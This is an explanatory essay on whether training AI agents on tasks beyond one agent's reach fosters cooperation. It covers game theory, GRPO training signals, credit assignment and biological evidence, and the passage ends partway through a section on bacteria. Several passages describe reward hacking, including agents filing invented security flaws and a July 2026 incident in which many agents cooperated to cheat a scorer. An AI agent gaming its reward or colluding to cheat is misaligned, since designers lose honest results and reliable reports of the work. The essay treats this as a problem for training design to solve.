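# Do tasks that no single agent can solve teach AI agents to cooperate?

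## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal in steps. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. Companies increasingly run many agents side by side, and the agents do not always work well together. Some researchers would address this by training agents on tasks beyond one agent, meaning tasks that a single agent cannot solve reliably but that several agents working together can. Agents that divide the work would succeed more often than an agent working alone, which would mostly fail, so training would reward dividing the work and agents would do it more often. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what else an agent can do when it cannot solve a task alone.

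### Responses to a task that is too much for one agent

Suppose an agent has to search fifteen open-source software projects for security flaws, but its run ends after 500 steps. Reading one project carefully takes about 200 steps, so the whole search takes about 3,000, which would use up the runs of six agents. These numbers are illustrative, but the task resembles one in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where 45 agents searched fifteen projects together.

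The agent may fail, for example by running out of steps while reading the third project. It may adapt, changing its own method or skill until it can do the task alone. For example, it might write a script that scans all fifteen projects for a dangerous pattern, then read only the lines the script flags. It may delegate, handing most of the projects to other agents while staying responsible for the whole search. Engineers call the agent that divides the task an orchestrator and the agents that receive the parts of it sub-agents. Or it may join a larger structure, a group that divides the work and succeeds or fails together. The group doesn't need a leader. One member might look for memory errors in every project while another checks what the rest have found.

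Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as transferring authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up a task. In their account, an agent with a task can do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, pass it to another agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. These options differ in the resources they are expected to use and in their level of confidence, so an agent may sensibly work alone even when help is available.

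The idea of joining a larger structure comes more from biology. Softmax, a company that studies how agents come to share goals, describes in *scaling alignment* how single cells learned to specialise as muscle, nerve or liver and came to share the goal of the organism's flourishing. It runs simulations in which agents learn alongside one another. It expects that small groups, if they align, will form larger and more capable agents, which can then form groups of their own, though this is so far a research plan.

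Besides failing, adapting, delegating or joining, the agent can game the scoring. For example, if the scoring program only counts reports, the agent can file invented flaws. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, which Tomašev and colleagues define as exploiting loopholes in the reward signal to score highly while subverting the designers' intent. Groups can also do this, and in a July 2026 incident a large group of agents cooperated to cheat. Finally, the agent can report that it cannot do the task. It might stop after two projects, say that 500 steps will not cover fifteen, and ask for more steps. This may well be a lone agent's best option for the person who wanted the search, but a program that counts flaws rewards it no more than silent failure.

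### What makes a task unsolvable

An agent may be unable to solve a task for quite different reasons, and the reason determines which responses can pay.

Some tasks need two actors, or two sets of information, at once. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) built a game world with such tasks in *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds*, where agents must act in sync or hand something over. In Cogs vs Clips, a game from Softmax's *the alignment league benchmark*, agents gather resources, manage energy and run assemblers on an asteroid, and Softmax says an agent can do none of this alone. Team members share one score and can communicate only through movement and a few visual symbols. Greater skill does not remove the need for a partner in these tasks, because a more capable agent still cannot be in two places at once or know what only another agent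 has read. An agent gains nothing by adapting alone unless it can guess the missing information or find a way around the rules.

Needing another agent's help does not guarantee getting it. In the environment used in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), each agent has tasks that require information held by other agents, and agents lose nothing by sending it. Under identical conditions, some language models reached about 80% of the maximum performance and others stayed below 20%. A model's general capability did not predict its performance. The models were tested as their developers had released them, with no training on these tasks, so the result describes how existing models behave and leaves open how such training would change them.

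Other tasks merely need more steps, time or memory than one agent has. The flaw search is one of these. Language models also have a limited context, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) explains why this favours several agents. Anthropic's multi-agent research tool used 3.75 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single agent did, and models at the time could not have made good use of so much text in one context. An agent that does five independent subtasks in a row still has the first four in its context when it reaches the fifth, whereas five agents would each have only their own. The advantage is large only when the subtasks need little shared context. Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant tasks divide this way, but how many real tasks do is an open question.

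A single agent may become able to solve a task of this kind alone, either because it finds a shorter method or because its developer lengthens its context or raises the step limit. It then no longer needs other agents. To maintain the pressure to cooperate, a designer has to keep making the task bigger as the agents improve.

An impossible task is one that no agent or group can solve as specified, such as a search for flaws in code that has none, or a programming test that requires an output the instructions forbid. Any passing score must come from cheating or a scoring error. Recruiting more agents can't produce an honest solution, though the extra agents may help with cheating. Agents earn a reward for reporting the problem only if the designer included one.

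At first, an agent often cannot tell these cases apart because each looks like repeated failure. The designer may not know either, particularly with many automatically generated tasks. A batch meant to teach cooperation can therefore include some tasks that teach individual skill and others on which agents can score only by cheating.

### How reward changes behaviour

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. In an agent built on a language model, the model's numerical parameters largely determine the policy. A reward is a number that a scoring program or a person gives for what the agent did. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Over many thousands of adjustments, a well-rewarded action that the agent first took only occasionally, by chance, can become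 routine.

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, the discounted sum of rewards at successive steps. In the flaw search, a state is everything the agent has read so far, an action is its next command, and the reward might be 1 for each genuine flaw.

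Tasks for several agents often use a shared reward, meaning that every agent receives the same number for the group's result. This aligns the agents' interests, but it also allows free riding, which is sharing in the reward without contributing to the work. If five of six agents find all the flaws in a search while the sixth does nothing, all six receive the same reward, and training reinforces the sixth agent's idleness as well as the others' work. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent or action deserves credit for a joint result.

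People who hope that hard tasks will lead to cooperation often speak of selective pressure, a term from evolution for whatever makes some behaviours more common over time. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a simulation in which this pressure works much as it does in nature. Agents search a grid for food and water while avoiding hazards, and each offspring's neural network changes randomly at birth. Better gatherers leave more offspring, so their traits spread.

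Training by reward changes the policy of an existing agent, with no births or deaths, and a person decides what counts as success. Natural selection removes animals that cannot feed themselves and leaves room for those that can, whereas training usually leaves an agent that scores zero on every attempt unchanged. This is stalled learning, which happens because the procedure has no successful attempt to strengthen.

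Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that evolution and reward can only refine behaviour that has already appeared, and that complex useful behaviour hardly ever appears by chance. The difficulty grows exponentially when two or more agents must explore together. If each of two agents independently finds its half of a joint solution once in a hundred attempts, both find their halves at the same time once in ten thousand. For four agents, each with its own part to find, the rate is once in a hundred million. Evolution and reward therefore can't favour cooperation on a task that requires it until some agents have cooperated on that task at least once.

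Language models have read a great deal about how people divide work, so they do not start from chance. Anthropic thinks they have inherited the content of people's history of working together but may not have acquired the disposition to cooperate that this history produced in people.

### Who expects what

Leibo and colleagues suggest that other learners, more than difficulty as such, can get an agent past the exploration problem. They compare two games on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A lone player who must surround as much territory as possible soon finds the best answer, placing stones along the edge, and has nothing left to learn. Add an opponent with white stones and the game becomes Go, which has occupied players for millennia. Each improvement by one player creates a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. A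 learner in an autocurriculum explores without setting out to, because its surroundings keep changing and it keeps meeting new situations.

They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge its gaps. The sequence can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each strategy displacing the last and nothing accumulating. The clearest successes they cite in machine learning, such as the Go program AlphaGo, come from competition between two players, which is evidence for growing skill more than for cooperation. They also point out that a group can restrain free riders by punishing them, but every member would prefer that somebody else did the punishing, which creates another free-rider problem.

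Seven years later, Leibo co-authored a broader criticism of current practice with Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026). *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that developers train AI systems as if each were alone in the world, on fixed text, against fixed reward models and with fixed tests. In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities P and the reward function R do not depend on the policy. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other programs respond to it, so the probabilities it faces become P_π, which differ from P and shift with its behaviour. The right model is then a Markov game, in which several players' policies change together.

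From this they derive what they call the self-undermining property. Let θ stand for the system's parameters and J for its performance in use. Then

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the direct gain from a better policy when the other parties don't change their behavior. The sum adds the effects of their responses. If those responses hurt the system enough, its performance in use falls while its training score keeps rising. The derivation assumes that the responses do hurt, which is plausible for rival pricing programs but much less so for teammates with a shared reward, whose adjustments tend to help. The formal result is therefore a reason not to train a system alone if it will be used among strangers and rivals, but it is little guide to how a team performs on a joint task.

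Trivedi and colleagues also answer the claim that competitive pressure will produce cooperation by itself. They say selection favours cooperation when partners meet repeatedly and can identify each other, reputation and punishment work, and selection can act before the damage accumulates. AI systems in use often meet anonymously, and their owners can retrain them at any time. A designer can build all the missing conditions into a training environment, but the resulting habits might not survive outside it. The paper also defines "cooperation" more broadly, as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, which may include competition. Trivedi and colleagues reject treating cooperation as a task to solve, so agents that learn to divide up a search for flaws would not satisfy them.

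Anthropic reached a related conclusion in August 2026 from experiments on its Claude models. It found that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning models individually. It calls for environments that exert the kinds of social pressure that evolution exerted on people, and for social computing systems redesigned for actors that can copy and improve themselves. Stronger models did better in some of the tests, so the finding is only that intelligence is not enough. Anthropic's proposal is also broader than training on tasks that no single agent can solve. It lists norms, reputation and recourse among the things that shaped human coordination, and a task does not supply any of these just by being too big for one agent.

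The opposing view is that a better single agent makes cooperation unnecessary. Kellogg (2025), in *Multi-Agents Are Out, PID Controllers Are In*, expects multi-agent designs to give way to one smarter agent that plans, acts and checks its own work in a loop. He argues that one agent is simpler, and that if the model is clever enough for the simpler design, further improvement depends on computing power. His example was Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which was not a multi-agent system as far as he could tell in March 2025. By August of that year, Epoch AI was describing how Claude Code handed subtasks to sub-agents.

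Kellogg and Epoch AI both appeal to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat structure that people build in by hand. Kellogg infers that the extra agents will disappear, while Epoch AI infers that only the hand-written roles will, and that developers will train models to decide for themselves how many agents to start and how to divide the work.

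Research has not settled the matter. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, support something close to Kellogg's position. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested whether the gain from a team also shrinks in simulated customer service as the model improves. They could not tell, though they recommend a single agent as the default there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that no single agent, however capable, handles every part of a rich, open-ended task efficiently. *AGIs as collectives* gives an economic reason to doubt that there will be only one agent. Anyone who has one very capable system will want to copy it many times, and copies that produce new knowledge work more efficiently if they share it.

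Kellogg's argument is strongest for tasks that are too large for one agent's budget, because budgets grow. It hardly applies to tasks that need two actors at once, or to tasks where another party holds the information and must be persuaded to share it.

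## Theory: when failure alone favours working together

Even when a task needs two agents, each still has to decide whether to rely on the other. Game theorists study this decision with the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. As *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* retells it, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can desert and catch a hare alone.

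### Relying on a partner

Suppose two agents can attempt a task together or work alone. If they succeed together, each gets a reward of 4. An agent that works alone gets 3, and one that tries to cooperate without a partner gets 0.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Agent works alone | 3 | 3 |

If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating yields an average reward of 4q and working alone yields 3, so cooperating is better only if q is above 0.75. An agent whose partner cooperates seven times in ten does better alone, although both would get more reward if both always cooperated.

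The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither agent gains by changing only its own choice. In one, both cooperate, and in the other, both work alone. Mutual cooperation has the higher payoff, but working alone is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against a partner that picks at random. Working alone has a payoff of 3, while cooperating with such a partner has an average payoff of 2.

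Now suppose no single agent can solve the task, so working alone earns a reward of 0. Cooperating still earns 4q, so it is the better choice whenever q is positive. The simplest theoretical argument for training on such tasks is that they remove the reward for working alone.

Both calculations assume that each agent maximises only its own average payoff, chooses without consulting the other and loses no payoff by trying. If trying lowers the payoff by 1, the partner has to cooperate more than a quarter of the time for cooperating to beat idling. If q is exactly 0, cooperating gives no higher payoff than idling.

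An agent in training does not work out q and then choose. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training procedures, shift the policy a little at a time in whichever direction raises the expected reward. If the two agents cooperate with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, the first agent's expected payoff in the original game is

4θ₁θ₂ + 3(1 − θ₁),

and its slope with respect to θ₁ is 4θ₂ − 3. Training therefore makes the first agent more cooperative if θ₂ is above 0.75 and less cooperative if it is below.

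Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* an upper limit on how often two such learners end up cooperating when θ₁ and θ₂ start at values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For these payoffs the limit is 7/16, or about 44%, which is the chance that at least one agent starts above 0.75. The actual rate can be much lower. With very small updates and no sampling noise, the agents end up cooperating only if θ₁ + θ₂ starts above 1.5, which happens one time in eight.

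Tang and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on harsher versions of the game in which an agent that cooperated without a partner lost between 5 and 100 points. The agents rarely reached the cooperative outcome, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

If working alone gives a reward of 0, the slope is 4θ₂. This is positive whenever the partner cooperates at all, so exact updates lead to cooperation from any such starting point, though slowly if θ₂ is small.

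Tang and colleagues' remedy was to train agents on many versions of the game with randomly altered payoffs, pick those that did best in the original game, and train them further there if necessary. Removing the solo payoff is one such alteration, and a designer may need to remove it only temporarily. Agents that have learned to cooperate almost every time will have no reason to stop when working alone later has a payoff of 3, because their rate of cooperation will still be well above the 0.75 threshold. This holds only among partners with the same training. With a stranger who cooperates 60% of the time, working alone is again the better choice.

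### A way to cheat restores the threshold

An agent that can't do the task alone may still be able to get a reward alone by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. If the loophole gives 3, the agent has its old solo option back and cooperates only if q is above 0.75. If it gives the full 4 every time, cooperating is never the better choice.

Suppose instead that the loophole works with probability s and earns 4 when it does. Cooperating is then the better choice only if q is greater than s, meaning the partner is more reliable than the loophole. Early in training, when agents seldom cooperate, even a loophole that works one time in five may be the better choice. The designer can make the loophole less valuable by catching and penalising attempts to use it. If the scoring program catches half of the attempts and gives each of those −4 instead of 4, a loophole that would otherwise always work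 earns zero on average.

The same calculation applies to an agent that adapts until it can do the task alone, although a designer who mainly wants the task done may not mind. If exploiting the loophole takes several agents, they still have an incentive to cooperate, but in order to cheat, as a large group of agents did in July 2026.

### What training learns from a task that nobody solves

The argument so far assumes that the agents cooperate at least occasionally and that training uses the result. On a hard joint task, this may take a very long time to happen.

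Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model attempts the same task several times, and the procedure compares the attempts with one another. It gives each attempt an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes the attempt more or less likely in future. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, give a common form:

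A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here R_i is the reward of attempt i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable.

If one attempt in a group of 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so training strongly favours the success. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. Without ε, the formula would give 0 divided by 0 in these cases, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantage to 0.

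If two agents each independently try the cooperative action with probability p, and success requires both to try it, a joint attempt succeeds with probability p². A group of 16 attempts then contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p²)¹⁶. The table gives this probability for tasks that need one, two or three agents.

| Each agent's probability p | One agent needed | Two needed | Three needed |
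|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 48% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 78% | 35% |

At p = 0.05, only one joint attempt in 400 succeeds, and about 96% of the groups contain no success, so the agents learn nothing from them. At p = 0.3, more than three quarters of the groups contain a success. A single agent with a 5% chance of finding the right action would succeed at least once in more than half of its groups, so most of the loss at p = 0.05 comes from needing a partner.

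A trainer can keep sampling until a group contains both a success and a failure. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), this takes about 10 attempts on average if one in ten succeeds. For the pair at p = 0.05, it takes about 400. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) samples extra tasks and filters out those on which all attempts fail or all succeed. This saves computing power on ordinary tasks, but early in training it would discard nearly all of the tasks meant to create pressure to cooperate.

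In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) calculated that tasks give the most signal when attempts succeed half the time. For very large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, the average size of the advantage is 2√(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability of success, and this is largest at P = 0.5. For two independent agents, P = 0.5 means that each already cooperates about 71% of the time. This kind of training is therefore much better at making existing cooperation reliable than at starting it.

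The figures in the table also assume that the agents decide independently, but two copies of a model that read the same plan may tend to make the same choice. In the extreme case where both cooperate in the same 5% of attempts, the share of groups with at least one success rises from 4% to 56%. Letting agents talk before they act could therefore matter more than making either of them more skilful.

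Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that when some tasks are easier than others, uninformative groups are at least as common as the average success rate would suggest, and usually more common. They trained a model on school mathematics using groups of four attempts. In one logged run, 69% of the groups gave no signal, and in 55% of all groups every attempt failed.

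When a whole group fails, the advantage is zero because each attempt is compared with the group's mean. Nie and colleagues instead set the advantage to 2R − 1, which gives every failure −1 even if the whole group fails. With groups of four, this raised accuracy after training to 73.8%, against 28.4% with the usual normalisation and 25.5% with no training. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%, so making more attempts gave much of the same improvement.

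When every attempt in a group fails, this rule makes those attempts less likely and so shifts probability towards everything else the model might do. Nie and colleagues proved that on average this raises the chance of success, provided the model already has some chance. The size of the increase depends on how quickly the success probability responds to a change in the policy. For two agents that probability is p², whose slope is 2p, or only 0.1 at p = 0.05. The rule therefore helps least on joint tasks where success is rare, which is where help is most needed. The experiments tested one model solving problems alone, so they don't show how well the rule would work for a team.

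GRPO often also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier version of itself. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this penalty still acts on the model when the whole group gets the same reward. But the penalty carries no information about the task, so it can't teach the agents to cooperate.

Repeated failure also does not show that a task is impossible. Guo and colleagues point out that a correct solution may exist but be too rare for the model to produce within the allowed attempts.

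Making a task unsolvable for one agent therefore removes the incentive to work alone, but it also leaves agents with no reward to learn from until they succeed together. At p = 0.05, joint success is equally rare in both versions of the game. If working alone earns a reward of 3, agents quickly learn to work alone. If it earns 0, training stalls until the first joint success.

Designers can reduce the discovery barrier by rewarding partial progress, but any partial credit that an agent can earn alone is another reward for working alone. If that credit is worth c, cooperating gives a higher expected reward only when q is above c/4. For agents that start out cooperating 5% of the time, c must be below 0.2.

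Even that is too generous under GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose each agent has its own reward, and an agent works alone in 15 attempts out of 16 and cooperates in one. The cooperative attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 if it scored higher than the others and −3.9 if it scored lower, however small the difference. While cooperation is this rare, training strengthens it only if the partner joins in more than half the time, even if the partial credit is just 0.1. A safer design rewards only steps towards the joint solution, such as sending a partner information it needs, though agents may then send useless messages to get the reward.

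### Free riding when the group has a spare member

In the stag hunt, the hunters succeed only if both take part. Many real groups have more members than a task needs, so an agent can hope that the others will do the work. Economists call the simplest model of this a threshold public good, meaning a benefit that everyone receives once enough members have contributed.

Suppose there are three agents and the task needs two. Success pays each of the three 4, whether it contributed or not, and contributing costs 1. Each of the other two contributes with probability y, independently. An agent's own contribution changes the result only if exactly one of the others contributes, which has probability 2y(1 − y). Contributing therefore pays only when

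4 × 2y(1 − y) = 8y(1 − y) > 1,

that is, for y between about 0.15 and 0.85.

Below 0.15, the agent would probably contribute alone and waste its effort. Above 0.85, the other two would probably succeed without it. If all three agents adjust in the same way, a group that starts between these values rises to about 0.85, and one that starts higher falls to it. At 0.85, the group succeeds about 94% of the time. A group that starts below 0.15 falls to zero.

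The agents can do better by settling into roles. If two always contribute and the third never does, the group always succeeds and no agent gains by changing. The total payoff is 10, compared with 9 if all three contribute, so the group loses nothing when one agent is idle. In this game, free riding harms the group only when the agents have not settled which of them will be idle, or when too few contribute at the start.

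When two agents are both needed, contributing is worthwhile if 4y > 1, which means any y above 0.25. There is no upper limit, because an agent is still needed even when its partner is certain to contribute. Needing every agent removes the temptation to free ride, but it makes cooperation harder to start in a larger group. If five agents are all needed, contributing is worthwhile only when y⁴ is above 1/4, so each of the others must contribute at least 71% of the time. Adding a spare member to the pair lowers the starting threshold from 0.25 to 0.15, but allows some free riding later.

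In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied a related game in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each player receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. If the multiple is greater than 1, any effort level is stable when all five players choose it, including zero. Making players care about one another's rewards helped in the two-player stag hunt, but in this game even having several such players did not always help.

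The public-good calculations assume that agents are alike, choose independently and bear the full cost of their own contributions. In language-model training, contributing has a cost only if the designer penalises something such as the amount of text produced, or if the work uses up steps that could earn reward elsewhere. Without a cost, contributing never lowers an agent's payoff, but it barely raises that payoff if y is close to 1.

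### Shared reward and credit assignment

Designers can also change the incentives by changing who receives the reward. If each agent in the original stag hunt receives the pair's total instead of its own payoff, each gets 8 when both cooperate, 6 when both work alone, and 3 when only one cooperates. Cooperating then gives the higher expected reward when 8q + 3(1 − q) > 3q + 6(1 − q), or when q is above 0.375. Sharing the reward halves the threshold because each agent's reward now includes its partner's gain from cooperation.

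Peysakhovich and Lerer proved a more general version for two-player stag hunts. The more weight either agent gives to the other's reward, the wider the range of starting beliefs from which both end up cooperating. They assume that each agent picks its best response to what it expects of the other and then updates that expectation in the right direction. In their policy-gradient experiments, making only one agent care about its partner's reward worked almost as well as making both do so, though neither guaranteed cooperation.

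The drawback of shared reward is that each agent's reward depends largely on what the others do. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, take two requirements for a good team reward from earlier work by Wolpert and Tumer. An agent's reward should rise when the group's does, and it should be sensitive to what that agent does. A fully shared reward fully meets the first requirement but often meets the second poorly.

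In the three-agent game, if each of the other two agents contributes with probability y, a contribution raises the chance of success by 2y(1 − y). That is 50 percentage points at y = 0.5 but only 9.5 at y = 0.95. Over 16 attempts, chance variation can easily hide a 9.5-point difference, so training has trouble distinguishing a useful agent from an idle one. Credit assignment is therefore hardest when the rest of the group is reliable, which is also when free riding is most tempting.

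When one agent experiments, it adds noise to the result, and the others may learn the wrong lesson. If each of n agents tries something new with probability ε, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, as Matignon and colleagues show. For six agents that each experiment 5% of the time, this happens in about 26% of attempts.

Individual rewards make credit assignment easier. In the three-agent game, a personal bonus of more than 1 would make contributing worthwhile at any value of y. But all three agents would then contribute when two are enough, and each would have a reason to do whatever the scoring program counts as contributing, whether or not it is useful.

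### Why independent learners may settle for the safe option

A group with a shared reward and no free riders can still learn the wrong thing. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) distinguish independent learners, which ignore or are unaware of the other agents, from joint-action learners, which learn the value of combinations of actions. An independent learner judges each action by the rewards that followed it, regardless of what its partners were doing.

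*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) shows how this goes wrong in a game where both agents receive the same reward.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The best result is for both agents to play a. But if the partner is still choosing at random, playing a earns 3.3 on average, b earns 3.7 and c earns 4.3. Both agents therefore drift towards c and end up with 7. By then neither can reach the better result alone, because an agent that switches to a while its partner plays c gets 0. This is relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer an action that does tolerably with any partner to one that does best with the right partner.

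Wei and Luke say that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. That is true if rewards are shared and partners choose evenly among their actions, but partners may not choose evenly during training. In the shared-reward stag hunt, which has only two actions, agents that start out cooperating 5% of the time are far below the 37.5% threshold and will learn to work alone.

A task that no single agent can solve removes this trap if it offers no partial credit and no penalty for trying. If every number in the table except the 10 becomes 0, action a is the only one that can earn a reward, and independent learners come to prefer it once they have found it. Partial credit that agents can get without playing a restores the other rewards, which brings the trap back.

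Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found the problem in both main families of learning methods: value-based methods, which estimate how much reward each action will bring, and policy-gradient methods. Their remedy, like Tang and colleagues', first trains agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transfers what they have learned to the original.

Another remedy is to judge an action by the best reward it has earned instead of its average reward. In Wei and Luke's game, this makes action *a* the most attractive, with a best reward of 10. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to tasks with many steps, where agents learn from the most promising of several possible next states.

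Judging an action by its best result works well if rewards are predictable, but if they are partly random, the highest reward an agent has seen may be luck. Wei and Luke's lenient learners therefore start by judging actions by close to their highest reward, so that partners' early mistakes count for little, and gradually move towards the average. A scoring error that occasionally gives a high reward would similarly mislead a learner that judges by the maximum, because one such reward is enough to make the action look good.

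## Evidence from biology and human groups

Animals, microbes and people have long faced tasks that none of them could do alone. Biologists and psychologists have studied whether this hardship made them cooperate, and in some cases have estimated whether the hardship or the cooperation came first.

### Birds that help at other birds' nests

In a minority of bird species, some adults delay breeding and help feed other birds' chicks, usually their parents'. Biologists call this cooperative breeding. It is most common where temperatures are high and rainfall is erratic. For a long time the accepted explanation was that a young bird in such a place would probably fail to raise chicks alone (a low payoff for working alone, in stag hunt terms), so it lost little by helping.

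Rubenstein and Lovette (2007) compared species of African starlings in *Temporal variability drives the evolution of cooperative breeding in birds*, and their results supported this explanation. Species with helpers tended to live in savannas, where rainfall varies greatly from year to year. Rain determines how many insects the birds have to eat, and Rubenstein and Lovette suggested that helpers let a family cope with dry years and raise more broods in wet ones.

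But the same pattern would appear if birds that already had helpers were better able to move into harsh places. To find out which happened, Cornwallis, Botero and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation facilitates the colonization of harsh environments*, classified 4,707 species and counted 154 as cooperative, meaning that at least one nest in ten had a non-breeding adult helper. For 308 species, they had data on climate and on how often females mated outside the group. Among species in the harshest 30% of climates, 28% bred cooperatively, compared with 7% of the rest.

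These data describe living species, so the order of events has to be inferred from the family tree. If several related species in harsh climates have helpers, and their nearest relatives in mild climates have them too, helping probably began before any of the species moved. If their nearest relatives live in equally harsh climates and have no helpers, the species probably lived in harsh climates before helping began. Closely related birds tend to live in similar climates, so researchers can estimate the climate an extinct ancestor lived in. Cornwallis and colleagues found that the ancestors of cooperative species lived in much the same climates as the ancestors of other species.

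They then fitted a model of how often lineages change. Each lineage is in one of eight states, depending on whether it has helpers, a harsh climate and females that mate widely. Only one of these three traits can change at a time, so there are 24 possible changes, each with its own rate. Four of these rates are relevant to the order of events.

| Change | Starting from | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
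| Helping begins | a mild climate | 0.02 |
| Helping begins | a harsh climate | 0.01 |
| Lineage moves to a harsh climate | no helpers | 0.02 |
| Lineage moves to a harsh climate | helpers | 0.05 |

Only the relative sizes of the rates matter here. A lineage without helpers in a mild climate can become one with helpers in a harsh climate either by the climate changing first or by helping beginning first. Multiplying the two rates on each route gives 0.0002 for the first and 0.001 for the second, so the second is about five times as likely over a short period.

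The estimates are uncertain, however. The estimated rate at which helping begins in harsh climates has a standard deviation twice its size, and 45% of the fitted models set the rate to zero. Only 45 cooperative species had complete data, and 21 of those lived in harsh climates. A separate analysis of possible causal chains also favoured the idea that helping came first, but it used the same species.

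Mating habits did differ before cooperation evolved. In the ancestors of cooperative species, an estimated 4% of broods contained chicks fathered outside the group, compared with 20% in the ancestors of other species, though both figures are very uncertain. If a mother has only one mate, a helper at her nest is raising full siblings, which share many of its genes.

Hardship seems to have mattered after cooperation had evolved. Females of cooperative bird species came to mate with multiple males more often in harsh climates than in mild ones. Species without helpers showed no such difference. Cornwallis and colleagues suggest that helpers in harsh places did not have the option to leave and breed alone, so they stayed even when the chicks were less closely related to them. If so, hardship kept existing groups together by removing that option.

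*Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding* (Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues, 2017) analysed 3,005 bird species and concluded that young birds evolved to stay with their parents after they could feed themselves, and only later evolved to help. In *What drives cooperative breeding?*, Koenig (2017) summarises that families formed in productive places and began helping when conditions worsened and varied more within the year. This account gives hardship a larger role than Cornwallis and colleagues do, because hardship led families to start helping, but in neither account did it make solitary birds form groups. The two studies also measured different things, since Cornwallis and colleagues based their index of harshness on variation between years.

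Other evidence is more mixed. *Environmental stability and the evolution of cooperative breeding in hornbills* (2013) links helping among hornbills to stable climates. *Multiple benefits of alloparental care in a fluctuating environment* reports that, within single species, helpers have raised breeding success only in bad conditions, only in good ones, or in both, depending on the study. The clearest case of hardship increasing help is in *Social restructuring during harsh environmental conditions promotes cooperative behaviour in a songbird*, which found that superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, more often took risks in winter to distract a predator from a bird in distress. The birds already lived in a society of nested groups, which were rearranged in winter.

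### Bacteria that feed each other

Bacteria evolve fast enough for researchers to watch, whereas bird studies have to infer past evolution. In *Novel cooperation experimentally evolved between species*, Harcombe (2010) grew two species together on lactose, where neither could live alone. One was a mutant of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could digest lactose but could not make methionine, an amino acid it needed. The other, *Salmonella*, could not use lactose and fed on waste from the *E. coli*. Some *Salmonella* evolved to release methionine, although making it slowed their growth.

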